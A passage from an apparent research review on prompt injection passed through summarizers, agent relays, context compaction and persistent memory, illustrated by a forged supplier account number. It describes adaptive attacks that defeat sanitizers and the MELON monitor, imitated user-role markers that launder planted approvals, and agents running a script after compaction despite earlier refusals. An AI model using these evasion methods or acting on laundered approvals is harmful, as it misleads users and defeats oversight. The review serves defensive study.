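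The same imitation succeeded in only 16–22% of cases when the model classified each log. Pandey and Bhujang conclude that summarizing is the riskier task, though part of the difference comes from their scoring. For classification, only a "benign" label counted as a success for the intruder, while for summaries an omission or a softer description was enough. The study also used one older model and artificial logs. Even so, it shows a kind of harm that Wang's test wasn't designed to find.

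An omission of this kind can also get past an agent's permission checks. Suppose the Northfield page carries a warning from the real firm that criminals are sending false account details, and text an attacker placed elsewhere on the page leads the summarizer to leave the warning out. The attacker would have influenced the summary even though none of the attacker's words appear in it. The summary's label would reflect that influence only if it were based on what the summarizer read rather than on the words that survived.

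### A forged record and a careless reader

Delegation between models can also spread a falsehood that contains no instruction. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested this in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. (The first author is not the Wang of *Kill-Chain Canaries*.) They wrote 180 short fictional facts, such as who had designed a treaty, and stored a genuine record of each among other files. They then added forged records that contradicted the genuine ones. A careful reader could notice that each forgery was older than the record it supposedly corrected and lacked the catalog entry that every genuine record had.

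In one arrangement, a strong model searched the files itself. In another, it had to rely on a report from a second model, which was either weaker or equally strong. The table shows for how many of the 180 facts the final answer was the forger's.

| Product and forgery | Strong model reads the files | Weaker model reads them and answers | Strong model relies on the weaker model's report | Strong model relies on an equally strong model's report |
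|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, false expert note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, false expert note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

The relay added almost no errors in these tests when the reader was equally strong, but with a weaker reader, errors rose toward the level of the weaker model working alone. Delegation over files without forgeries caused no errors in either product. Wang and Mannby conclude that the reader's weakness causes the failure more than delegation itself does. This matters for web summaries because developers often give that job to a small, cheap model. Claude Code's web-fetch tool, for example, uses one.

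Claude Code's logs also contain the reports that the strong model received. With the five forged documents, a strong model that read the files itself pointed out the missing catalog entry in all 180 runs, while the weaker model's report mentioned it in only 96. The strong model accepted the forgery in 54 of the 84 runs where the report left this out and in 21 of the 96 where the report included it. The weaker model chose what to include, so this comparison can't prove that the omission caused the errors, and omission didn't predict errors with the false expert note. Still, the results for the forged documents are consistent with the summary keeping the claim and dropping the reason to doubt it.

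In the Claude Code tests, Wang and Mannby removed the strong model's file tools, so it couldn't open the files and check, as it could in normal use. They also report that the attack didn't transfer to a code repository, where one search would reveal the truth. When they repeated a test on the same fact, the two outcomes differed 13% of the time.

The agents resisted explicit instructions wherever the researchers tested them, but documents that looked like records fooled them. These systems would have appeared safe in a test that planted only commands.

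Removing the two suspicious signs produced the most worrying result for the Northfield case. Claude Code's strong model then accepted a forged correction on 175 of 180 facts when it read the files itself, and on 173 when it relied on the weaker model. Codex accepted it every time in both arrangements. Nothing in the text of the Northfield page shows that the new account number is forged either, so neither a better summarizer nor letting the acting agent read the page would help.

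### From a fooled worker to the next agent

In a further experiment by Wang and Mannby, an attacker tried to convince a worker model of a false answer. The worker then reported its conclusion to an aggregator, a model that combines reports from others. The aggregator saw neither the attacker's argument nor the original passage. When the worker was fooled, the aggregator repeated its false conclusion in 751 of 757 cases. The five aggregators tested included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, which the attacker could not manipulate directly. With an honest worker, the aggregators made no errors in 780 runs.

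The aggregators had little chance of doing better, since their only evidence was the worker's report. A more capable model can't detect an error from a plausible sentence alone. When the aggregators also received the source passage, they made no such errors in 780 runs (95% interval up to 0.47%), although the workers were fooled as often as before.

This check worked because the source passage was genuine. If the acting agent checks the Northfield summary against the Northfield page, it will find the same false account number and may become more confident in it. Rereading the source can catch the summarizer's mistakes, but the agent needs an independent source to catch false information in the original.

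In one of the coding agents, a simple warning worked about as well as consulting the original record. The forgery succeeded in 15 of 40 runs without a defense, 3 of 40 when the weaker model had to quote the original record, and 1 of 40 when a checking model was told only that the files might be unreliable. The samples are too small to separate the last two results.

The warning gave the model roughly the information that a visible low-integrity label would give. Showing the label to the acting agent may therefore reduce harm, and the surrounding program can also use the label to block a payment. But the forgeries in this test still had two suspicious signs that a wary model could notice. Only the program's check would work on a forgery without such signs.

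Models also seem to infer trust from the way a message reaches them. Wang and Mannby delivered the same false report, character for character, by two routes. Models accepted it in 102 of 120 runs when it came as the result of a tool call to a sub-agent, and in 18 of 39 when it came as a message from a fellow agent. This supports the explanation for Claude Haiku's behavior in the reversed relay. If a framework supplies no label, the acting agent may use the delivery route as a label instead, and models tend to trust the route by which an in-house sub-agent's summary arrives.

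### When a summary drops the word "unverified"

A summary can gain unearned trust even when no attacker is involved. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) examines claims that come with a note saying nobody has verified them, such as a requester's statement that someone has authorized an action. Five ordinary summarizers kept the claim but lost the note's meaning in 10–13% of outputs. Models that compress an agent's memory generally lost it more often. This loss matters because weakening or removing the note changed the decisions of monitor models, which allow or block actions.

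If an integrity label exists only as words in the text, a summarizer can delete it as easily as any other words. If each summary had a 10% chance of losing the label, it would survive five summaries only 59% of the time. A program that stores the label separately avoids this loss because the summarizer never has to reproduce it.

Summaries can also make repetition look like agreement. *LaunderBench* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that reports a founding date of 1204 as widely documented. Every page the agent found gives that date, but they all trace back to one anonymous forum post whose author admitted guessing. An agent that receives only the words "widely documented" can't tell that there was a single source. Louck's memory monitor ignores agreement among untrusted sources for this reason.

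*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tests a remedy in chains of five agents. Its framework stores each claim separately from the claim's source, evidence and support status, and passes all of these to the next agent. This preserved the meaning of claims better than passing only text, and reduced unsupported additions. The framework gives the next agent, or a person, the information needed to question a claim, but it doesn't decide whether the claim is true.

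A record of origin can also help against deliberate attacks. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) built a system of six agents and had each one sign its messages cryptographically and attach a list of earlier contributors. The success rate of injections passed between agents fell from 31% to 2.8%. These rates aren't comparable with those for fixed attacks, because they revised failed attacks to get past the agents' instructions and reported the worst result among three older models.

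A valid signature on the Northfield summary would prove that the company's summarizer wrote it and that nobody altered it on the way, but the signature would be valid even if the account number were false. To trace the number to a stranger's page, the acting agent's program would need a list of contributors that included the documents the summarizer had read.

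## Tests with attackers who write for the summarizer

Most of the attacks in the relay experiments did not change in response to what the summarizer did with them. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or tunes the attack against a particular defense, for example by checking what a summary keeps and rewriting the page until the planted instruction gets through.

### Why fixed attacks make a filter look strong

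A test with fixed attacks estimates an average. Let p(a) be the probability that attack text a gets past a summarizer. A test with n texts then estimates

(p(a₁) + p(a₂) + … + p(aₙ)) / n.

An attacker needs only one text that works, so the risk depends on the largest p(a) among all the texts the attacker can find. Suppose, for illustration, that a summarizer always drops 999 out of 1,000 planted instructions and passes on the remaining one in 90% of runs. The average success rate in a fixed test of all 1,000 would be 0.09%, but an attacker who finds the exception would succeed 90% of the time and could put it on every page the agent might read. Wang's 0 successes in 164 runs put an upper bound on the average success rate of the attacks in that test, but not on the largest p(a).

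An adaptive test searches by trial and error for the attack that works best. The tester writes a text, runs it against the defense, scores the result and uses the score to write a better text. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses this way, using automated methods and a competition that drew more than 500 people. Some of the defenses were meant to stop injections, and others to stop users from getting harmful answers out of a model. The designers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

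Adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in the data it reads, compared with 2% for AgentDojo's fixed attacks. They also succeeded over 90% of the time against three of the four detectors that screen text for injections, and 71% of the time against the fourth. Automated search can understate what attackers can achieve. On a subset of cases that both people and a search program attacked, the program succeeded in 69% and the people, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

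One of the 12 defenses, MELON, uses a summary as a check, though none of them is a summarizer. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarize the tool results. If both runs make the same tool call, MELON flags the call as injected. When the attacker knew this design, the search found instructions that took effect only in the original run, and 95% of attacks succeeded. The same text can therefore affect a model differently when it is summarizing than when it is acting. A page needs a similar effect to pass through a summarizer and still steer the acting agent.

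### A model that rewrites every tool result

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly testing summarizing as a defense. In the paper, a model called the Sanitizer, or tool-output firewall, sits between an agent and its tools. It receives the user's task and each tool result, and rewrites the result without anything that looks like an injection. The agent reads only the rewritten version. A summarizer usually shortens the text more, so it may drop more of an attack, but in both cases the agent acts on a model's rewrite of untrusted content.

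The Sanitizer did very well on standard benchmarks. These are the attack success rates with GPT-4o as the agent:

| Benchmark | No defense | With the Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0% |
| τ-bench, with data-stealing attacks added | 56.1% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 8.3% | 0.3% |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.8% | 16.3% |

Without attacks, the Sanitizer lowered the share of AgentDojo tasks the agent completed from 83% to 74%. Under attack, it raised the share from 50% to 69%.

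Bhagwatkar and colleagues took these results partly as evidence that the benchmarks are too easy. Many of the planted instructions have telltale formatting, such as special tags. Agent Security Bench has a different fault, since it forces the attacker's tools into the set the agent uses and counts any call to them as a successful attack. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from about 74% to 9% with no defense.

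They then attacked the Sanitizer in three stages on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, trying a harder stage only where the easier ones had failed. AgentDojo's own attacks never worked. Seven templates that disguise the instruction as harmless information succeeded in 12.5% of cases. An attacking model that had information about the defense and revised its text over ten rounds raised the total to 30%. The same procedure reached 75.5% against PromptArmor, which uses a model to find suspected injections and then deletes them. Rewriting the whole result was therefore a much better defense than deleting parts of it, but the attack success rate was still far above the zero that the benchmarks had suggested.

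Bhagwatkar and colleagues write that the Sanitizer had a non-trivial failure rate only against the adaptive attacker. But their figures suggest that the weakness may not be limited to adaptive attacks, because the templates account for more than 40% of the successes and someone could use them without seeing how the system responds.

The 30% is the share of cases in which at least one attempt worked, not the chance that any one poisoned page will work, so it can't be used directly in the earlier calculation for an agent that reads a hundred pages. It also probably underestimates what a patient attacker could achieve, since ten rounds is a short search. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026) describes campaigns of 500 rounds by attackers who typed directly to the model. In these campaigns, the strongest defenses that relied on a model held for 247 to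 277 rounds and then failed almost completely. They would have appeared secure in a test that stopped after 200 rounds. With output filtering, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks.

A designer who relaxed an agent's restrictions because the Sanitizer scored zero would thus be relying on the wrong figure. The Sanitizer still makes attacks harder, which is a good reason to use one alongside the restrictions.

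### When the rewriting model follows the instruction itself

Paraphrasing is closer to summarizing than deletion is, and it has a poor record as a defense. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had an agent's own model rephrase outside text before the agent used it. With full access to the models, they searched for text whose paraphrase would work as an attack. These attacks succeeded more than half the time, as did their attacks on seven other defenses. The two models were small and are now old, and an attacker can't inspect a commercial summarizer in this way. Still, the experiment shows that rewording alone doesn't guarantee that an attack will fail, because the attacker can plan for it.

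Even fixed attacks can defeat a paraphraser, and a test may miss it. In *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026), paraphrasing seemed to protect the final model well. When the researchers looked at the paraphrased texts, they found that the paraphrasing model had carried out the planted task itself in 82.7% of cases. The final model then received no instruction to obey, so the runs looked secure.

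A summarizer without tools can't pay anyone, but if it follows an attacker's instructions, its output is whatever the attacker asked for, and the acting agent receives it as an in-house summary. Testers have to read the summaries too, because counting only the acting agent's forbidden tool calls would miss these cases, much as a search for planted markers misses the omissions that Pandey and Bhujang found.

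*PARSE* (2026) presents a design for cleaning documents before an agent reads them. It found no evidence that simple paraphrasing lowered the attack success rate across the benchmark, even though the attacker didn't know how the system worked.

### Attacks planned for a chain of agents

In a group of AI agents, the ones that summarize often dilute or neutralize injections before they can affect the group's final decision, according to a progress report on a project by Michael Mahoney, Benjamin Erichson and Zhipeng Wei, posted on SoS-VO, a site for security research projects. The team then used automated search to look for injections that also include instructions for the agents in between to preserve them. In initial experiments, these injections survived summarization and influenced later agents. The report is undated and gives no success rates, so it shows that such injections exist but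 not how often they work.

In *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) first tested two known attacks that had succeeded in 37% to 77% of attempts against single agents. Both had a 0% success rate against Magentic-One, LangManus and OWL, three frameworks in which several agents share a task. In one case, a deceptive pop-up on a web page fooled the browsing agent, but the instruction never reached an agent that could do damage.

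The researchers then planned the attack around the chain. They questioned each system through its public interface to learn which agents it contained and how work passed between them. They used this to choose a route from an agent that reads outside content to one with the power to act, and worded the planted text to look like a normal subtask to each agent on the way. In LangManus, for example, the browsing agent reports the subtask to a supervisor, which passes it to a planner, which tells a file-handling agent to delete a file. These attacks succeeded in 40% to 78% of attempts on the three frameworks, and in 85% on two real applications across 20 scenarios.

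The rise from zero somewhat overstates the effect of planning. Against single agents, a click on a pop-up or a wrong answer counted as success for the older attacks, while success in the multi-agent systems required a harmful action such as deleting a file. The agents in the chain also pass on tasks as well as summaries, so the figures don't isolate the effect of summarizing. And the attacker needs to be able to question the system, which the unknown author of the Northfield page may not be able to do. Within those limits, the result shows that the 0% didn't mean the chain was safe, since the older attacks weren't written for it.

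Liang and colleagues also built a prototype defense that adjusts how much agents trust one another based on their place in the chain. In preliminary experiments, it blocked 94.8% of the spread.

### Sanitizers that passed their own adaptive tests

Some designers test their filters against adaptive attackers and report that the filters hold. In *PISanitizer*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) instruct a small model to read a document and do whatever it says. They then delete the words the model attends to most as it begins its answer. This creates a trade-off for the attacker, because the more strongly a planted instruction commands a model, the easier it is for the filter to detect. The researchers tried six attacks designed to escape this trade-off, four written by hand and two produced by automated search, and none succeeded more than 4% of the time.

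Some of the same researchers broke PISanitizer a few months later. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for testing many defenses in the same way. Its adaptive attack has a model rewrite the planted instruction in ten styles, many of which make it look like a natural part of the document, and then revise it according to how the defense reacts. Averaged over 13 sets of tasks, fixed attacks succeeded against PISanitizer 4% or 11% of the time, depending on the type, while the adaptive attack succeeded 86% of the time. The model behind the filter had only four billion parameters, and a stronger one might have resisted more, but all three tests used the same model and differed only in the attack.

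In two of those sets of tasks, the model had to summarize government reports or news articles. The planted instructions were to include content such as a phishing link, an advertisement or a false notice that a service was down. With PISanitizer in place, the adaptive attack succeeded in every case on both sets. No second model acted on these summaries, but anyone who used them would have received the attacker's content.

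SONAR, the filter that Datta and colleagues propose, splits a document into sentences and uses a small model to score whether each one supports or contradicts the user's request. It removes the sentences that stand out as contradictory, along with neighboring sentences that are closely connected to them. The scoring model doesn't generate text, so an attacker can't get it to carry out a task. But the filter removes at least one sentence from nearly every document, including harmless ones, and this lowered performance on clean inputs by about 4 percentage points.

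Datta and colleagues tested SONAR with an attack optimized to hide the contradiction, with repeated instructions, and with instructions broken up among harmless sentences. The highest attack success rate was 2.4%. These are good results, and a filter that can't follow instructions has an advantage over a summarizer that can. But the evidence is limited to a handful of attacks devised by the people who built the defense, as it was for PISanitizer before PIArena. Datta and colleagues warn that a determined attacker with full knowledge of SONAR might find a way around it.

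A failed attack may only mean that the attacker wasn't good enough. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, trained a model to write injections by rewarding it whenever one worked. Their results for Meta-SecAlign, averaged over the 13 sets of tasks from PIArena, show how much the measured strength of one defense depends on who attacks it:

| Attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed attacks, better of two types | 7% |
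| Search with feedback, best of three methods | 21% |
| RL-Hammer, an earlier trained attacker | 48% |
| PISmith, trained on 100 examples | 87% |
| PISmith, trained on 300 more varied examples | 99% |

A designer who had stopped after the test in the second row could have truthfully claimed that Meta-SecAlign resisted most adaptive attacks. Yin and colleagues also ran PISmith against seven other defenses, including PromptArmor and a similar filter called DataFilter. None of them both withstood the attack and left the model useful for ordinary work.

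*RAISED* (2026), a method for training models to resist injections, sets a good example of how to report a failed search. When its developers ran PISmith against their models, the attacker found no successes to learn from in most configurations. They wrote that a failed optimization run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and left the runs out of their results.

### Injection rates in recent models

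A stronger model can make a better summarizer, as Claude's results in Wang's relay showed, but frontier models from 2025 were still vulnerable to injections. In PIArena, Geng and colleagues planted plainly worded instructions in passages that models used to answer questions. These fixed attacks succeeded 31% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 70% against GPT-5 and 83% against Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models may do better.

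The rates are high compared with the near-zero figures in many agent tests, partly because the tests count different things. An attack in PIArena succeeds if the answer includes something the attacker asked for, such as an advertisement. GPT-5 answered 81% of the questions correctly under attack, so it must often have followed both the user's and the attacker's instructions. A summary written this way would be useful but contain a planted line, which a reader would have little reason to distrust.

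Getting an agent to take a harmful action is harder. On AgentDojo, none of six fixed attacks succeeded more than 2% of the time against GPT-5-nano, a smaller version of GPT-5. Yin and colleagues' trained attacker succeeded in 24% of attempts, and in 52% after training on a wider range of tasks. Given ten attempts, it succeeded at least once in 75% of cases. The fixed attacks therefore failed mostly because they were weak.

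Adaptive attacks also work against agents that look at web pages as images. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026) reports that they compromised two kinds of web agent in about 92% of cases, averaged over 10 or 11 defenses. Against one defense, SnapGuard, the success rate on one of the agents rose from 16% to 81% once the attacker adapted. Adapting could add little against most of the other defenses, because non-adaptive attacks already succeeded at least 87% of the time.

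### False facts need no tuning

Filters for planted instructions aren't built to remove false facts, such as the account number on the Northfield page. Geng and colleagues also tested planted text that gave a false answer to the user's question and didn't have to contain a command. It misled the undefended model 81% of the time. The rate was 67% with PISanitizer, 78% with DataFilter and 82% with PromptArmor, without the attacker adapting to any of them. SONAR would probably keep the account number too, because a sentence that gives a supplier's bank details doesn't contradict a request to find them.

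A filter designed to preserve facts may even help this attacker. When a document reads like instructions, *PARSE* extracts the facts, rewrites the text around them and tries again if any fact is missing, which keeps the document useful. Its developers acknowledge that an attacker could exploit this rule by presenting harmful content as a fact. They have no remedy and have not measured how often such an attack succeeds. In the bookkeeper's case, the rule would treat the false account number as a fact that the rewritten page must contain.

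## Summaries that become an agent's memory

An agent that runs for hours summarizes its own history as well as the pages it reads. It then works from the summary, usually without the original text. If the bookkeeper's agent visited the Northfield page in the morning, by the afternoon it may have only a note that Northfield takes payments to an account ending in 4471. A wrong label on that note can affect every later payment to the firm.

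### Compaction and persistent memory

A context window has a fixed size, and a long session eventually fills it. The program around the model then makes room by compacting the session:

1. It gathers the conversation so far, including the user's messages, the model's replies and the tool results.
2. It asks a model to summarize this material. The instructions usually ask for the user's goals and restrictions, exact names and numbers, and the next steps.
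3. It drops most of the old conversation from the context window.
4. It inserts the summary, and the agent continues from there.

Persistent memory works in a similar way between sessions. A model turns what happened in one session into short notes, the program stores them, and a later session retrieves the notes that seem relevant. Persistent memory is optional, but any agent that runs long enough has to compact, as Dabirsiaghi points out in *Compaction Laundering* (2026). A memory store also gives the program a natural place to check each note before saving it, whereas a compaction summarizer has to process the whole conversation at once.

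*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes permission to store a text from "activation authority", the right of a stored text to influence a later action. The bookkeeper's agent has good reason to remember which account number it found on the web, but that doesn't mean it may use the number for a payment.

### How a web page's text becomes the user's

Information about who wrote a text can be lost before the text reaches the summarizer. Some programs pass the conversation as a list of messages, each with a separate field for the speaker's role, such as user or tool. Others join the messages into one string and put a marker before each to show whose it is. A web page can include an imitation of the user marker. Unless the program neutralizes the imitation, the text after it reaches the summarizer in the same form as a message from the user.

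Even with correct roles, the summary may have no place to record where each statement came from. A note giving Northfield's new account number reads the same whether the bookkeeper typed the number or it came from a stranger's page.

The program can also misattribute the finished summary when putting it back into the conversation. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the program inserted the summary as a user message. The code of eight other agents and toolkits, including Gemini CLI and LangChain, does the same. Everything in the summary, including any facts from a web page, then appears in the conversation as the user's own words.

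Fei and colleagues used Progent, which checks tool calls against rules, to measure the effect of that position. In their version, a model wrote new rules from each new user message. They took simulated banking sessions in which the agent had read an attacker's instruction, and put a summary of each session where the user's message would be. The new rules named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 cases. When the researchers supplied the same summaries as tool results, the rules named it in none of 28 cases, although every summary contained the account number.

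### Planted approvals in nine coding agents

Dabirsiaghi tested how often a summarizer records a stranger's text as the user's instruction. The text, planted in a tool's output, was a false statement that the user had already approved running a setup script. If the agent's format marked the user's messages, the planted text included an imitation of that marker. Dabirsiaghi used each agent's own compaction prompt and method of passing the conversation to the summarizer, and ran each combination five times on three models. A run counted as laundering only if the summary presented the approval as the user's and didn't indicate another source.

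| Coding agent | How the summarizer receives roles | Approval recorded as the user's |
|---|---|---|
| pi, opencode, Aider | Flattened into text | 15 of 15 runs each |
| OpenHands | Flattened into text | 14 of 15 |
| Cline | Flattened into text | 13 of 15 |
| Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | Kept in a separate field | 0 of 15 each |

The models and the approval were the same throughout, so the split probably comes from the agents' software. But the zeros come from small samples. An agent with no successes in 15 runs could still have a true success rate of up to about 22%. For all four agents together, with no successes in 60 runs, the rate could be up to about 6%.

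The planted text often survived in the summaries from Codex and Continue too, but the summarizer attributed it to a document, and some summaries flagged it as a possible injection. A summarizer can therefore preserve a text's origin if the program supplies it. However, when Codex compacts locally, it inserts the summary as a user message, so giving the summarizer input with correct roles doesn't guarantee that the summary will have the correct role.

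In pi, summarizers recorded the planted text as the user's in 87% of cases when it carried the imitation marker, and in 6% of cases in a plain-text control. The misattribution therefore came mostly from the marker rather than from what the text said. The 6% shows that a summarizer sometimes drops the source even without a marker. This happened in 28% of cases when Dabirsiaghi applied Gemini CLI's prompt, without its warning about injections, to flattened text.

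The warning itself gave limited protection against the marker. On flattened text, it lowered laundering from 53% to 46% with an Anthropic model, from 83% to 62% with an OpenAI model and from 86% to 60% with a model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer. Gemini CLI doesn't flatten roles, so these figures apply to a hypothetical agent that flattens its history and relies on a warning.

pi scores lower in an earlier experiment in the same paper, where its laundering rate was 67% to 69% across models from three labs, compared with 100% in the table. Dabirsiaghi doesn't explain the difference, but the earlier experiment shares its data with the plain-text control and so probably mixed texts with and without the marker. If about 78% of them had it, rates of 87% and 6% would average out at 69%. That leaves the gap between 87% and 100%. A true rate of 87% would produce 15 successes in 15 runs about one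 time in eight. However, pi also recorded the approval in all 21 runs of a separate test of context length, so the earlier set may have included texts that were harder to launder.

### Repeated compaction

Planted instructions often weakened as agents passed them on in the relay experiments, but they mostly persisted when an agent's memory was summarized repeatedly. Dabirsiaghi compacted the same history five times in a row, in 18 chains for pi. The planted text was present in 72% of chains after every round, and the summary attributed it to the user in 67% after every round. The summarizer rewrote the text each time, and the summaries roughly doubled in length over the five rounds.

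In compaction, the summarizer's task includes preserving the user's instructions. Once the first summary lists the approval among them, every later summarizer is right to keep it. By then the program has also discarded the tool output that would have shown where the approval came from, so the first compaction is the one to protect.

### From a false approval to an executed command

A false approval in memory does harm only if the agent acts on it. Dabirsiaghi gave pi's summaries to a simple test agent that could run commands without asking anyone, and counted how often it ran the attacker's script. The script was harmless and ran in an isolated container. For comparison, some histories contained a genuine approval from the user.

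| Length of history, in tokens | False approval in the summary | Script run after false approval | Script run after genuine approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | not tested |
| 26,000 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 112,000 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | not tested |
| 263,000 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Each row covers only five runs, so the individual fractions are rough. But the agent ran the script in all 10 runs with the two shorter histories and in only 4 of 10 with the two longer ones, a difference that chance would rarely produce. When no approval had been given, it never ran the script.

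A genuine approval lost as much of its effect in the longer history as the forged one did, so the added length didn't help the agent detect the forgery. In a long session, the approval becomes one line in a detailed summary, and the agent more often investigates before acting. A model rated the approval's prominence in each summary, averaging 5 out of 5 for the two shorter histories and 3 for the longest. An attacker may be able to restore that prominence by moving the planted text to the end of the history, which raised executions from 2 of 5 to 4 of 5 at about 260,000 tokens. Planting the text four times lowered executions to 0.

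Dabirsiaghi also ran the whole attack on pi itself, with a scripted user and pairs of sessions that differed only in the planted line. In three of six attacked sessions, the agent refused to run the script before compaction and ran it afterward. In one of the six clean sessions, the agent ran the script at the start, before any compaction. In the other five, it never ran the script, before or after compaction. In one attacked session, the agent read the script, noted several security problems and told the user that it hadn't run it. The summarizer kept those concerns but added that the user had now approved the script. When the user asked what came next, the agent ran it within seconds.

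When the summary kept the agent's earlier refusal, the refusal protected the user. In a further experiment, Dabirsiaghi added a thorough security review by the agent to the history, and the script then ran in only 1 of 40 attacked runs. Some of these attacks included forged findings in the agent's own voice, but the summarizers could compare these with the tool results and often rejected them. They had nothing to check a claim of user permission against.

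These rates apply to a harmless script and an agent with no outside controls on the commands it could run. In live tests, the agent never ran a script that would have stolen passwords or keys, even when its summary recorded an approval. Codex's default sandbox would have blocked the download regardless of the model's output.

### Checking a summary against the user's messages

The program that compacts a session still has the user's real messages. Dabirsiaghi used them for a check that runs after the summarizer finishes. For each statement the summary attributes to the user, the program measures whether the wording is closer to untrusted text than to anything the user wrote. If it is, the program keeps the statement but marks it as unattributed.

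At the recommended setting, the check caught 77% of laundered approvals and demoted 2% of 324 legitimate statements. A stricter setting caught 82% and demoted 9%, while a looser one caught 56% and demoted none. A version that required an exact match with a user message caught nearly all laundered approvals but demoted at least 72% of the legitimate statements, because a good summary rewords what the user wrote.

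Nobody has deliberately attacked the check yet. Dabirsiaghi expects that text written in the user's own style would probably evade it, so 77% is best treated as an upper bound. The legitimate statements also came from only four sessions. Keeping roles in a separate field is a better remedy because the program then doesn't have to infer where text came from by its wording. Neutralizing imitation markers before flattening should reduce laundering to about the plain-text rate.

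None of this deals with false facts. Fei and colleagues tested a case similar to the Northfield payment. A user gave the agent the landlord's account number and later asked it to pay the rent, but an attacker's notice presented a different account number as ordinary data. When a model wrote payment rules from a compaction summary, the rules allowed the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one rule-writing model and 59% with another. The rules never allowed it when the model worked from the user's own words. The summarizers were recent models that usually flagged planted instructions but rarely flagged the planted account number.

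Fei and colleagues prove that better summarizing can't fully solve this. Let p_L be the probability that a system accepts an account number from a legitimate record, and p_A the probability that it accepts one from a forged record. If the system has only the text to go on, then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the legitimate texts and the forged ones. It ranges from 0, when nothing distinguishes them, to 1, when a test could always tell them apart. An attacker who copies the usual format and chooses a plausible number can bring the distance close to 0. The system then has to accept forged and legitimate texts at about the same rate. Planted instructions to an AI system are easier to catch because legitimate invoices and notices don't normally contain them.

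The proposed remedy gives the agent and the permission system different inputs. The agent still reads the summary, but the model that writes the permission rules receives only the user's messages. The program attaches a cryptographic tag to each of these messages on arrival and preserves them word for word through compaction. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the program blocks all actions. In 40 attacked test sessions, no attacker's action succeeded. The design protects an account number that the bookkeeper states in a message. If the bookkeeper has the agent find the number on the web instead, someone still has to authenticate the source.

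### A low attack rate with a laundered memory

Text planted in an agent's persistent memory may be used much later, sometimes after weeks, so a test that looks too early can miss the damage. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured planting and use separately. In the first task, an agent read outside content and a model condensed it into memory. In the second, the agent retrieved the memory and could take a risky action that the user hadn't authorized. For example, a page might suggest resuming a certain workflow, and the model would save this as the user's own habit.

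In one condition, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote memories for tasks adapted from AgentDojo. The attack succeeded in 8 of 96 cases (8.3%), but in 95 cases (99.0%) the memory presented the outside content as the user's history, an established procedure or a confirmation. A tester who counted only harmful actions would have rated this memory as fairly safe.

The 8.3% measures the immediate risk in one later task with one model. For the attack to succeed, the agent had to retrieve the note, find it relevant and decide to act on it, and each of these steps could turn out differently with the same note. With memories written by a larger model from the same family, attacks on the AgentDojo tasks succeeded in 49% of cases. An agent may also use a note many times. If each use independently has an 8.3% chance of causing the action, ten uses have a 58% chance of causing it at least once. The 99.0%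 measures how often the record of origin was wrong.

Filtering the finished memories for signs of their origin left the attack success rate unchanged at 8.3%, because the memory writer had already removed those signs. Asking the writer to mention sources in the text, with no further check, didn't help either, and attacks succeeded in 21.9% of cases.

Xu and colleagues' own design stores the origin outside the text, where the model can't change it. Their rule applies the low-water-mark principle to each statement separately. If q is a statement in a memory and supp(q) is the set of observations that support it, then

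authority(q) ≤ the lowest authority in supp(q),

unless the program has recorded a specific approval from the user. Before a tool runs, the program finds the memories behind the call's arguments. Outside content is enough for reading, but payments, password changes and other actions with effects need the user's confirmation. A confirmation for one account can't authorize another.

This rule blocked every unauthorized risky action in the tests, and nearly all the confirmed risky actions still worked. That protection depends on correct labels. When Xu and colleagues forged 10% of the confirmations, attacks succeeded in 8.8% of cases. When they deleted 20% of the records of origin, no attack succeeded, but the share of legitimate actions that went through fell to 81.4%. The partly machine-checked memory rules of Louck and *PerMIT* also depend on correct labels. GitHub's related approach separates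 agents' memory by integrity level.

### Trust levels and trusted tools

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested what happens to such labels when content reaches memory indirectly. Singh's memory system, Nous, stores a set of probabilities for each fact, such as which database a company uses, and updates them with each new statement, giving more weight to statements from reliable sources.

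Judging reliability from the wording failed at once. Singh wrote false statements in a confident tone, and the system gave them an average reliability of 0.96 out of 1, compared with 0.25 for hesitant ones. Singh therefore capped each statement's reliability according to the channel it arrived on:

r = min(trust in the channel, reliability of the wording).

In a simulation, four trusted statements established a fact, and an attacker then sent up to 50 false ones through a channel with a trust level of 0.2. The false statements never changed the stored belief. Memories that instead kept the latest, most frequent or most confident value adopted the false one in every trial once the attacker had sent enough statements.

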